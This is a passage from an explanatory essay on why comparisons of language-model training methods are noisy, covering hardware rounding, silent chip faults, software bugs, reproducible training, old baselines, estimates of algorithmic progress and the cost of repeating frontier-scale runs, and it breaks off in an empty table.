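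That figure is a ratio of standard deviations. Because variances add and standard deviations don't, the share of the variance is 0.74², or about 55 percent. Even this share means little if, as Summers and Dinneen found, any one disturbance produces nearly the whole spread, because the shares of the separate sources would then add up to far more than 100 percent.

The evidence mostly suggests that rounding affects a trained model much as a change of seed does. Rounding errors usually go up about as often as down, and training magnifies even a one-bit change. Srivastava and colleagues note that models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions, which also happens with different seeds. If so, rounding adds to σ rather than τ, and adds little because the seed has already disturbed the run.

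A small consistent shift between types of chip is harder to rule out. If one chip rounded partial sums to the nearest value and another always rounded them toward zero, the second chip's errors would all shrink the sums. By the earlier formula, detecting a shift of 0.5σ would take about 63 runs on each type of chip. None of the studies here did that many runs on each type with language models.

The effect is also larger in the low-precision formats that developers increasingly use to reduce computation. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-word predictions changed with a 4-bit format as with a 16-bit format. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in the 4-bit format on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using each maker's ordinary software. The training losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward,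 typically by about 1 percent and at most by 20 percent. These are losses on single small batches, so we can't infer from them which chip would produce the better finished model.

### How reinforcement learning turns small errors into a bias

In reinforcement learning, rounding can have a consistent effect even when the rounding errors are unbiased. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program and train on them with another. Both programs calculate the probability of every token and should get the same result, but they divide the work differently, so they round differently.

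Suppose the sampling program gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while the training program gives both 0.50. The mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the training probability divided by the sampling probability, is −0.0198 for the first token and +0.0202 for the second. The sampling program chooses the first token slightly more often, so the average mismatch is about −0.0002 instead of zero. Over n tokens, the random part of the total grows in proportion to √n, but the part due to this nonzero average grows in proportion to n. In this example, both are about 2 in size after 10,000 tokens.

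Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured this in a 30-billion-parameter model. During normal training, the one-sided part was 7 to 10 percent of the average size of the mismatch. It later grew to 51 percent, and the model collapsed. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent by step 300. A standard correction delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. When the researchers changed the two programs so that they gave identical probabilities, the model kept improving for all 300 steps.

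This comparison mostly uses single runs, and a bad seed can also make training collapse. But the fall is very large, and the one-sided part grew as the explanation predicts. More seeds would show how often the ordinary programs fail.

The mismatch arises within a run, so it can occur even on a single cluster. But the cluster influences how a developer divides the work, and small differences matter. Starting from the matched programs, Zhu and colleagues restored the ordinary way of calculating just one kind of sum, and at least 93 percent of the mismatch came back in three such tests. The mismatch could also mislead a developer who compares two rewards. If one reward encourages longer answers, the bias builds up over more tokens, and the developer might blame the reward for a collapse that rounding helped to cause.

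### Chips that make silent errors

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that gives a wrong result without raising an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that Google encountered such faults about every one to two weeks while training Gemini, and that Meta had six incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3. A fault can persist in one machine for a long time, so it could affect many runs on the same cluster.

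In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and settings. A compiler fixed the order of operations, and all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

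The fault rates varied widely between machines. In one part of the calculation, the worst machine got about 3 percent of the values wrong, while several made no errors. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move) was at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's size.

During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. The drift rate was similar on most of the faulty machines, even though their fault rates were very different. This fits the idea that a fault only starts a divergence, which training then magnifies.

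The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent, and a model from a healthy run with the data in a different order scored 89.5 percent. Most of the faulty machines produced models that scored between 89.8 and 90.8 percent. Among the faulty machines whose results changed, most produced models that scored lower than the healthy machine's model on a mathematics set and higher on a science set. The researchers compared every faulty machine with the same healthy run, so chance variation in that run could explain both patterns.

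On one machine, however, the training loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier, but their models recovered. One such failure among 15 machines lowers the average score by about 6 points, even if the other 14 do no harm. Mild faults therefore act much like a new seed, but severe ones can lower a cluster's average.

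### Damage that the loss doesn't reveal

Faulty machines are rare and hard to study, so other researchers simulate them. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and recorded the wrong values they produced. It then inserted similar errors into 7,664 training runs of small GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU among 16.

Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value of 28.54, a margin chosen because fault-free runs also varied by up to that much. When the fault struck at every step in one 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.58, but 5 percent of the runs reached about 192 or more, a risk that an average over a few runs could easily miss.

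In some runs, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Tyagi and colleagues call this "gradual drift". The affected models scored lower on two language tests, so a normal loss curve doesn't rule out harm from the hardware. However, a new seed would also change the weights and scores somewhat, so the faults may not explain the whole drop.

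In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at different points in two small language models and recorded both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end. Attention, the part of the network that determines how much the model draws on each earlier word, sets those proportions using numbers called "queries" and "keys". Errors in these numbers barely changed the loss at first but left the largest rise at the end, so the damage could escape notice. Errors in most other places caused bigger jumps that soon faded.

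They explain that attention turns the queries and keys into proportions between 0 and 1, which shrinks extreme values and makes the error hard to detect afterwards. But the model has still drawn on the wrong words, and it learns from the result.

Hardware faults can do enough lasting damage to reverse the result of a comparison. In a model with 1 billion parameters, 813 simulated faults, each corrupting ten values, raised the final loss by 0.017 nats, while the spread between seeds is usually a few thousandths of a nat. Real faults are much rarer, and a large cluster dilutes some of them by averaging gradients over many GPUs. The experiment shows how such damage could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

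### Software that comes with the cluster

An apparent hardware effect may come from the software. In *Impact of GPU Uncertainty on the Training of Predictive Deep Neural Networks*, Pietrowski, Gajda and colleagues (2021) used four CPUs and eight GPUs to train a network to predict video frames. All twelve runs had the same starting weights. The average error was 0.077 on the CPUs and 0.011 on the GPUs, with hardly any variation within each group. The researchers suggested that random variation in the GPUs' calculations helped the network learn.

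The researchers had written the network with a software library called Chainer. When they repeated the experiment with another library, PyTorch, the large gap disappeared. They now suspect a bug in Chainer and have retracted the paper.

The original result appeared on twelve different machines and would have passed any significance test. But all twelve used the same library, so adding more machines could not have separated the effect of the chip from that of the software. Running both libraries on both kinds of chip, a crossed design, would have separated them with only a few more runs.

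The paper's smaller effects, including minor differences between types of hardware, did reappear in PyTorch. In the original experiment, the spread among the eight GPUs was about a quarter of the spread from changing the starting weights, which is further evidence that ordinary differences between GPUs matter less than the seed.

Hugging Face had to restart the pretraining of SmolLM3, a small open language model, because of a problem in how its software used several GPUs together. The team traced the problem to a random seed that the GPUs shared. When several GPUs divide a layer, each one generates random starting weights for its own part. If they all use the same seed, parts of the layer that should differ start with identical weights.

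This mistake does no harm when one GPU holds the whole layer, so a small test run on one GPU would not reveal it. Repeating the large run with new seeds would not reveal it either, because each new seed would again give every GPU the same numbers. Suppose a developer fit each copy of the baseline model on one GPU but had to split each copy across several GPUs for the new method, which needs more memory. The bug would affect only the new method, so every replicate would support the same wrong conclusion.

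### Training that repeats exactly

Developers can remove most of these differences by making training bitwise reproducible, so that repeating a run gives exactly the same weights. They have to fix the software, the seed and the order of the data, and make every sum give the same result each time, for example by fixing the order of the additions.

Adding results in a fixed order can slow training. A GPU calculates gradients for attention by splitting the work among many processing units, which add their results to the same totals. Normally each unit adds its result as soon as it is ready. In the reproducible mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, the units add their results in a set order, so some sit idle until their turn. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 37.9 percent.

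That figure is the worst case for this calculation alone. If the calculation normally took a fifth of the training time, the whole run would take about 12 percent longer. Qiang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing the order in which the units do their work, so that fewer of them need the same total at once. This made the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up a whole block of the network by about 5 percent on average.

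A fixed order on one cluster doesn't guarantee the same result on another, because the second cluster may divide the work differently and its chips may round differently. Srivastava and colleagues addressed this by training at a higher precision than they needed and rounding the results. Two chips then usually produce the same value, except when a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. In those cases, the first party records which way it rounded and the second party rounds the same way. The method gave identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for networks of up to 117 million parameters.

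CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' system, makes the order of addition irrelevant by avoiding rounding within the sums. It uses a format in which each number has 4 bits and shares a scale, always a power of two, with its neighbours. Every product in a sum is then a whole number of some common unit. If the sizes of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, each partial sum fits in the 24 binary digits of the 32-bit format without rounding. CertiSum checks this condition during training and uses a slower exact method for any sum that might fail it. On one collection of web text, 99.2 percent of the sums needed no more than 24 digits.

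With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical losses and weights throughout the 200 training steps. In another test, the researchers changed the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps, and the result still matched a run on a single GPU. On the AMD chips, CertiSum made each step take 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer for larger inputs and up to 77.3 percent longer for smaller ones. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2 percent for a system that reproduces runs only when the division of work stays the same. For an earlier system that works across different chips, they cite a run time 5.2 to 6.8 times as long. Two hundred steps is a short test, but an exact match is strong evidence that the method works as intended.

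Zhu and colleagues' system has almost no effect on speed, but it solves a narrower problem. It makes the sampling and training programs compute the same probabilities, though some of its gradients still depend on how the GPUs divide the work.

### What exact repetition can and can't separate

If a developer set up training so that each method produces the same model on either cluster, the hardware would contribute nothing to the gap between the methods. This helps a developer who can run each method only once, because it removes one unknown without extra runs.

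Exact repetition also makes faults easier to find, because a developer can repeat a few steps on another machine and any mismatch means something went wrong. Ma and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation, comparing checksums of the matrix calculations, but it did not detect the faults reliably. They suggest using a spare group of chips to continually recalculate other groups' work during training.

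But repeating a run exactly doesn't average out the luck of the seed. A hundred identical runs sample only one seed, so their scores would have a standard deviation of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that the method is perfectly reliable.

### The hardware that runs the test

Hardware can also affect a score after training, when the developer tests the finished model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the same models on five clusters with different GPUs. On AIME 2024, one model's scores differed by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. The weights were the same every time, so training can't explain the differences.

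Random sampling of answers could explain many of these differences. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated tests of one model. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst tests, because 30 independent answers can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

Their usual practice for this exam was to average ten tests with different seeds, which divides the standard deviation by √10. If they did this on each cluster, we can calculate how far apart five clusters would be if the hardware had no effect:

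| Standard deviation of one test | Expected gap between highest and lowest of five clusters | Chance of a gap of 8 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.7 | under 1% |
| 7 points | 5.1 | about 8% |
| 9 points | 6.6 | about 27% |

So sampling noise probably accounts for more than half of the 8-point gap, and possibly all of it. This gap is also the larger of the two reported, which makes it more likely to be an extreme value. With a standard deviation of 7 points, reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points between two clusters would take about 190 tests on each.

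Hardware can affect a model's answers even when random sampling is turned off. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 questions by always choosing the most probable next token. When they gave it four questions at a time on four GPUs, instead of one at a time on one GPU, 7 of the 32 answers changed, even though the software was in its deterministic mode. Once a tiny rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too. These changes can make answers better or worse, so the average score may not change.

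A developer can deal with evaluation hardware cheaply by testing both finished models many times on the same cluster, with the same software.

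## Whether the date of a run can be separated from its method

The date of a run matters only through what else has changed by then. A later run may have newer data, updated libraries and fewer bugs, and its engineers may have learned which settings work best. Its newer web pages may contain some of the test questions, with answers. The people who maintain the test may also have changed how it marks answers, which alters the scores of even those models that haven't changed.

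Medical researchers face a similar problem. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* warns that the patients, the disease, the standard of care and the way doctors assess results can all change during a long clinical trial.

### Old baselines

In a long project, developers often compare a new method with a baseline they trained weeks or months earlier. Statisticians call such a baseline a historical control. A concurrent control is a baseline trained in the same period as the new method, with the same code and hardware.

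The nanoGPT speedrun shows how misleading a historical control can be. According to *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that builds stronger baselines for the contest, the best recorded time with AdamW, a standard optimizer, was about 31 minutes when the overall record was 3 minutes. This tenfold gap reflects more than the choice of optimizer, because the AdamW entry came early and later entrants also upgraded their software, changed the architecture and retuned the settings. The *modded nanogpt* rules for timing a run also changed after the 21st record.

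Clinical trials give an idea of how large the bias can be. Before a randomised trial begins, its planners write down how well they expect patients on the standard treatment to do. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) checked these expectations for childhood cancer. In 34 of 47 comparisons, patients on the standard treatment did better than the planners had expected. The new treatments had a median advantage of 2.0 percentage points over the standard treatment, but this would have been 6.5 points if the researchers had used the planners' expectations as a historical control.

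Patients on the standard treatment did 3.8 points better than expected on average, but subtracting 3.8 points from every historical comparison wouldn't fix the problem, because the difference varied from trial to trial. The reported confidence interval implies that these differences had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance variation among patients would account for only about 5 points in a trial of typical size, so the rest must come from uneven drift or poor guesses by the planners.

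AI developers should expect a bias in the same direction. Software improves and engineers get better at tuning, so a baseline trained today would usually beat the old one. Developers who compare a new method with the old baseline therefore credit the method with those improvements.

Platform trials face this problem because new treatments join an ongoing trial and share its control group. The FDA, the US drug regulator, advises that the main comparison should generally use only concurrent controls, meaning control patients enrolled during the same period as those given the new treatment. According to PharmTech (2026), the FDA kept this advice in a revised draft of its guidance in June 2026 but acknowledged that earlier controls may improve precision.

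### Rerunning the baseline now

Suppose a baseline scored 70.0 in March and a new method scores 71.5 in June. The developer can find out where the 1.5 points came from by marking the March model again with June's grader, and then training the baseline again with June's data, code and tuning:

| Model | Marked in | Score | Likely reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained in March | March | 70.0 | |
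| The same model | June | 70.3 | Grader |
| Baseline trained in June | June | 70.9 | Data, code, tuning, seed |
| New method trained in June | June | 71.5 | Method, seed |

Marking the old model again takes little work, and the seed can't have caused the 0.3-point change because the weights are the same. The other two steps each compare two training runs. With σ at 0.5 points, each comparison has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so neither 0.6-point change is well established. The developer doesn't need to know the drift to estimate the method's effect, because that estimate uses only the two June runs and any drift they share cancels.

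With one baseline run at each date, a significance test would miss a drift as large as σ nearly nine times in ten. Finding no significant drift after one rerun is therefore a weak reason to add the March runs back in to gain precision.

The March runs are still useful as a check. Peto and Pike (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials*, suggest that when a trial's control patients do much worse than earlier patients did, a significant benefit from the new treatment is probably a fluke. Likewise, if the June baseline scores far below the March ones, the developer should suspect an unlucky seed or a bug before crediting the new method. Like Oksanen, Peto and Pike make an exception for very large effects, such as a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

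There is also a way to use old runs without assuming that nothing drifted, if the developer has trained some other method in both periods. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse this design. They estimate what the control group would score in the second period as

(1 − ϱ) × (new control) + ϱ × (old control + drift in the other treatment)

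where ϱ is a weight that depends on the group sizes. If all the control groups and groups on the other treatment are the same size, ϱ is 0.25. Suppose the baseline scored 70.0 in March and 70.8 in June, while method 1 scored 70.6 and then 71.6. Method 1 drifted by 1.0 point, so the corrected March baseline is 71.0, and the combined estimate for June is 0.75 × 70.8 + 0.25 × 71.0 = 70.85.

The variance of this estimate is 25 percent lower than that of the June baseline alone. But the new method's score is as noisy as before, so the standard error of the comparison falls by only about 6 percent. Training a second June baseline instead of repeating method 1 would have reduced the standard error by 13 percent. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the developer has another reason to run method 1 in June. The correction also requires the drift to be the same for every method. A software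 upgrade that helped method 1 but not the baseline would bias the result, and Bofill Roig and colleagues found that unequal drift can raise the rate of false alarms.

### Newer models at equal compute

Researchers who compare published models from different years usually can't rerun the old baseline, because many developers don't release their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a partial remedy. They studied 56 base models (models without a separate fine-tuning stage) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data, or choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmarks.

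They fitted the formula

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which models begin to beat chance, α is the slope after that point, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In judging significance, they treated each model family as a group, which is sensible because models from one family share most of a recipe.

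They then fine-tuned every model on the same task material before testing it. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support their explanation that newer models had already practised the kind of task in the test. In the first, they fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the task material. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones, and the gap disappeared when both groups then received the full fine-tuning. So practice alone can produce a gap of that size, though this doesn't prove that it did so in the newer models.

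The second experiment changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag when they were scored, as usual, by the text of the answers. A large advantage appeared when the models had to pick a letter instead, as in the standard version of MMLU. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the models were scored by text. If newer models had simply memorized leaked questions, the format should have mattered much less.

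The adjustment also changed conclusions about particular models. Models moved by 7.7 places on average in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Before adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but afterwards all three followed similar trends. The researchers also measured how much newer models had raised the best scores at each level of compute. After adjustment, a sixth of the original gain remained.

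König and colleagues use this work to argue that calendar time is "a prominent confounder" in studies of published models. A regression on architecture would also attribute to architecture any gains from changes that developers had made to the data to suit the benchmarks.

They caution that the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts. Suppose a newer model learned to reason through arithmetic problems in pretraining, and an older one can learn to do so from 600,000 exercises. Their adjusted scores would be equal, even though the newer pretraining was better for anyone who wants to use the model as it is. The adjustment suits a developer who will fine-tune the model anyway, but is less suitable for deciding whether a pretraining method works.

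### Progress as a leftover

Estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Researchers take models from different years, account for their compute, and attribute the remaining improvement to better algorithms. But the remainder is a date effect, which includes better data, better tuning and practice for the tests.

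Estimates made in this way vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a report on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 9× a year for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds error bars from about 1.1× to 300× across the literature.

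Differences between developers add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that one prominent estimate assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that shared progress over its study period reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5, while differences between developers amounted to a factor of up to 61. If the later models in a sample come from better developers, some of that difference will look like progress over time.

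### Training old methods today

Researchers can avoid much of this by rerunning the old methods alongside the new ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language-model designs from 2012 to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate from published models had put the total gain over those years at 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of small model on modern web text: the LSTM, the leading design before 2017; an early version of the transformer, which replaced it; and a modern transformer.

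At a small scale, the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Even with rough allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

They attribute most of the missing progress to the growth of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360×. A single invention from 2017 can therefore look like steady progress in every later year, because developers kept training larger models that benefited more from it. The apparent rate also depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates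 only part of the network for each word. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×, which makes the rate of progress zero on that baseline.

The small-scale results are much more secure than the 3,360× figure. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs.

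Their experiments held the data fixed, so they did not measure how much newer data contributed. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that better data far outweighs most recent changes to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a crossed design. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a small model with each of the 49 combinations. They also trained many of the combinations with different amounts of compute. At the largest compute budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

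This separates two parts of the date effect that always change together in published models. But the 12.0 should be treated with caution, because the researchers measured ability with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and newer collections use filters that select text partly by how much it improves such scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "higher quality" data often just contains more practice for the test. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages, which fits that suspicion.

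Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Each combination had only one seed, so the other 12 percent mixes noise with any real interaction. In terms of compute, the improvements overlap considerably. The separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years.

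Knowing what changed between two training runs is not enough to tell how much each change contributed if nobody repeats the old run. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compares the 2019 training of GPT-2, which cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, with the researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction, which cost $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the cost reduction to cheaper hardware and about 3 to better data and fewer passes over the same text, which leaves a little over 2 for more efficient software. But some of the figures behind this calculation could be wrong by a factor of four, so the software might have contributed almost nothing or a great deal.

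### What freezing can remove

Within a project, a developer can prevent many date effects by saving everything that might change and using the saved version for both methods:

| What might change | What to freeze | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | An archived copy | The method may work differently on newer text |
| Leaked test questions | The same archived copy | A method that memorizes more gains more from a leak |
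| Code and libraries | The complete software environment | Old software may not run on new chips |
| Grader | A saved copy, used to mark every model again | An outside company may change or withdraw its grader |
| Tuning | The number of trials and the rule for choosing | Engineers know better where to search for one method |

Freezing the software environment helps only if the new method also uses the frozen version. If the new method needs a newer library, the developer has to retrain the baseline with that library. A frozen environment also cannot control the condition of the machines, which may develop faults between March and June. To control for such faults, and for changes nobody thought of, the developer still needs concurrent runs with randomly assigned start dates.

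Engineers' knowledge is the hardest part of the date to hold constant, and training an old method today doesn't remove its effect. Gundlach and colleagues gave their LSTMs some benefit of hindsight by tuning the learning rate in the same way for every design and leaving out a technique against overfitting that older LSTMs needed but that did harm with plentiful web text. However, they found very little research on how best to enlarge LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning how to enlarge transformers. Better settings might narrow the gap between the two. Later work found settings that let SGD, a simple optimizer, train transformers nearly as well as Adam, although researchers had long believed SGD was much worse.

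A comparison can also underestimate a new method, because the baseline may have had years of tuning and the new method only a few weeks. This can happen even when both methods are run at the same time with equal numbers of trials.

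## What repeated runs would cost at frontier scale

Replicates, crossed clusters and concurrent baselines all require a company to train more models than it plans to release. Whether a frontier company can do this depends mainly on the share of its research computing that one training run uses. Companies seldom publish that share, but outsiders have estimated it.

### What companies spend

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

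Those totals include inference, the computing that answers customers' requests. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development (R&D) and about half for inference. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

Only part of the R&D compute goes to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that never come out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just disclosed their R&D compute spending in order to sell shares:

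| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of repeating every final run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

So at a share of about 10 percent, repeating all the final runs once would add about 10 percent to the research budget.

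The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips worked and what they cost per hour. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent if its video models are excluded. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for more of the computation than these shares of spending suggest.

### Ten runs instead of one

To compare two methods with n full-size runs each, a company has to train 2n models. It would have trained one of them anyway, so if one run takes a share f of the research budget, the extra cost is

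(2n − 1) × f

With five runs of each method and a share of 10 percent, the extra runs would cost 9 × 10, or 90 percent of the research budget. This assumes that all runs are the same size, none fails, extra chips cost no more than the others, and a single run accounts for the whole 10 percent.

The last assumption is wrong for OpenAI, whose share covers several models, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million, or 8 percent of the year's R&D compute. The true cost could be far from that, since the low ends of the ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

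GPT-4o was a much smaller run. The middle of Epoch AI's range is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the chips achieved 35 percent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, the run cost about $36 million, or 0.7 percent of R&D compute. The table shows the extra cost of a comparison at each size, as a percentage of the research budget:

| Runs per method | Extra runs | One run takes 10% | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o |
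|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 24% | 2% |
| 5 | 9 | 90% | 71% | 6% |
| 8 | 15 | 150% | 118% | 11% |

The earlier example, with a true difference of 0.8 points and a σ of 0.5, needed eight runs per method. In 2024, OpenAI could have afforded that many runs at the size of GPT-4o, but not at the size of GPT-4.5.

R&D compute made up about 42 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a 10 percent increase in it would have raised total spending by about 4 percent, and a 90 percent increase would have raised it by about 38 percent.

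For 2026, the share of a single run is harder to estimate. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. Renting the chips for it would cost about $800 million on the same assumptions as for GPT-4o. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting energy and the wear on hardware instead of rent.

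If OpenAI again devotes half of its compute to R&D, its research budget for 2026 will be about $25 billion. A run the size of Grok 4 would cost 3 percent of that, and nine more would cost 29 percent. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2.4 times that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. After another year of that growth, a run would cost $2.8 billion, or 11 percent of the budget, and nine more would use all of it. I would not rely heavily on either end of that range, since companies no longer disclose the size of their biggest runs.

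Larger budgets won't make the largest runs easier to repeat, because the cost of those runs grows with the budget. OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year, and Anthropic's roughly quadruples. But a run of any fixed size soon becomes affordable. Ten runs the size of GPT-4.5 would cost $3.9 billion at 2024 prices, which is 16 percent of a $25 billion research budget. If compute rental prices have fallen as fast as chips have improved (49 percent more performance per dollar each year), the ten runs would cost 7 percent of that budget.

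### What the company gives up

Repeated runs also take up chips and time. By the middle estimates, GPT-4.5 occupied about 63,000 H100s for four months. Ten such runs at once would have needed about 630,000 H100s, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2024, which was equivalent to about 386,000. A year later the fleet was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, and half of it went to R&D. Ten simultaneous runs would have used nearly three quarters of that half.

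A company can rent more chips at short notice, but at a higher price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's revised share prospectus as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending by You's figure. The average price of a chip-hour therefore understates what an unplanned repeat would cost. If the short-term price were 1.5 times the average (an invented figure), the nine extra runs would cost 135 percent of the research budget instead of 90 percent.

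Running the repeats one after another needs no extra chips but delays the answer. Ten four-month runs would take more than three years. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, if a company holds back its model for four months to repeat the run, a rival could then reach the same level with about 30 percent less compute. Epoch AI also calculates that training for more than about nine months is a mistake, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake the earlier one.

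The company can avoid the delay by releasing the first model and repeating the run afterwards. The repeat is then too late to affect that model, but it can still inform the next one.

The same compute could also train one larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law that allows a rough estimate of what splitting the budget gives up:

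L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss in nats, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Compute is about 6ND. For any amount of compute there is a best balance between N and D, and at that balance the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks in proportion to C^0.154. Dividing a budget into k equal runs therefore multiplies that part by k^0.154. With the compute of Grok 4, one run would reach a loss of 1.775. The last column converts the sacrifice into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that the compute behind frontier models doubles every 5.2 months:

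| Use of the budget | Loss of the best-trained model | Loss given up | Months behind the frontier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
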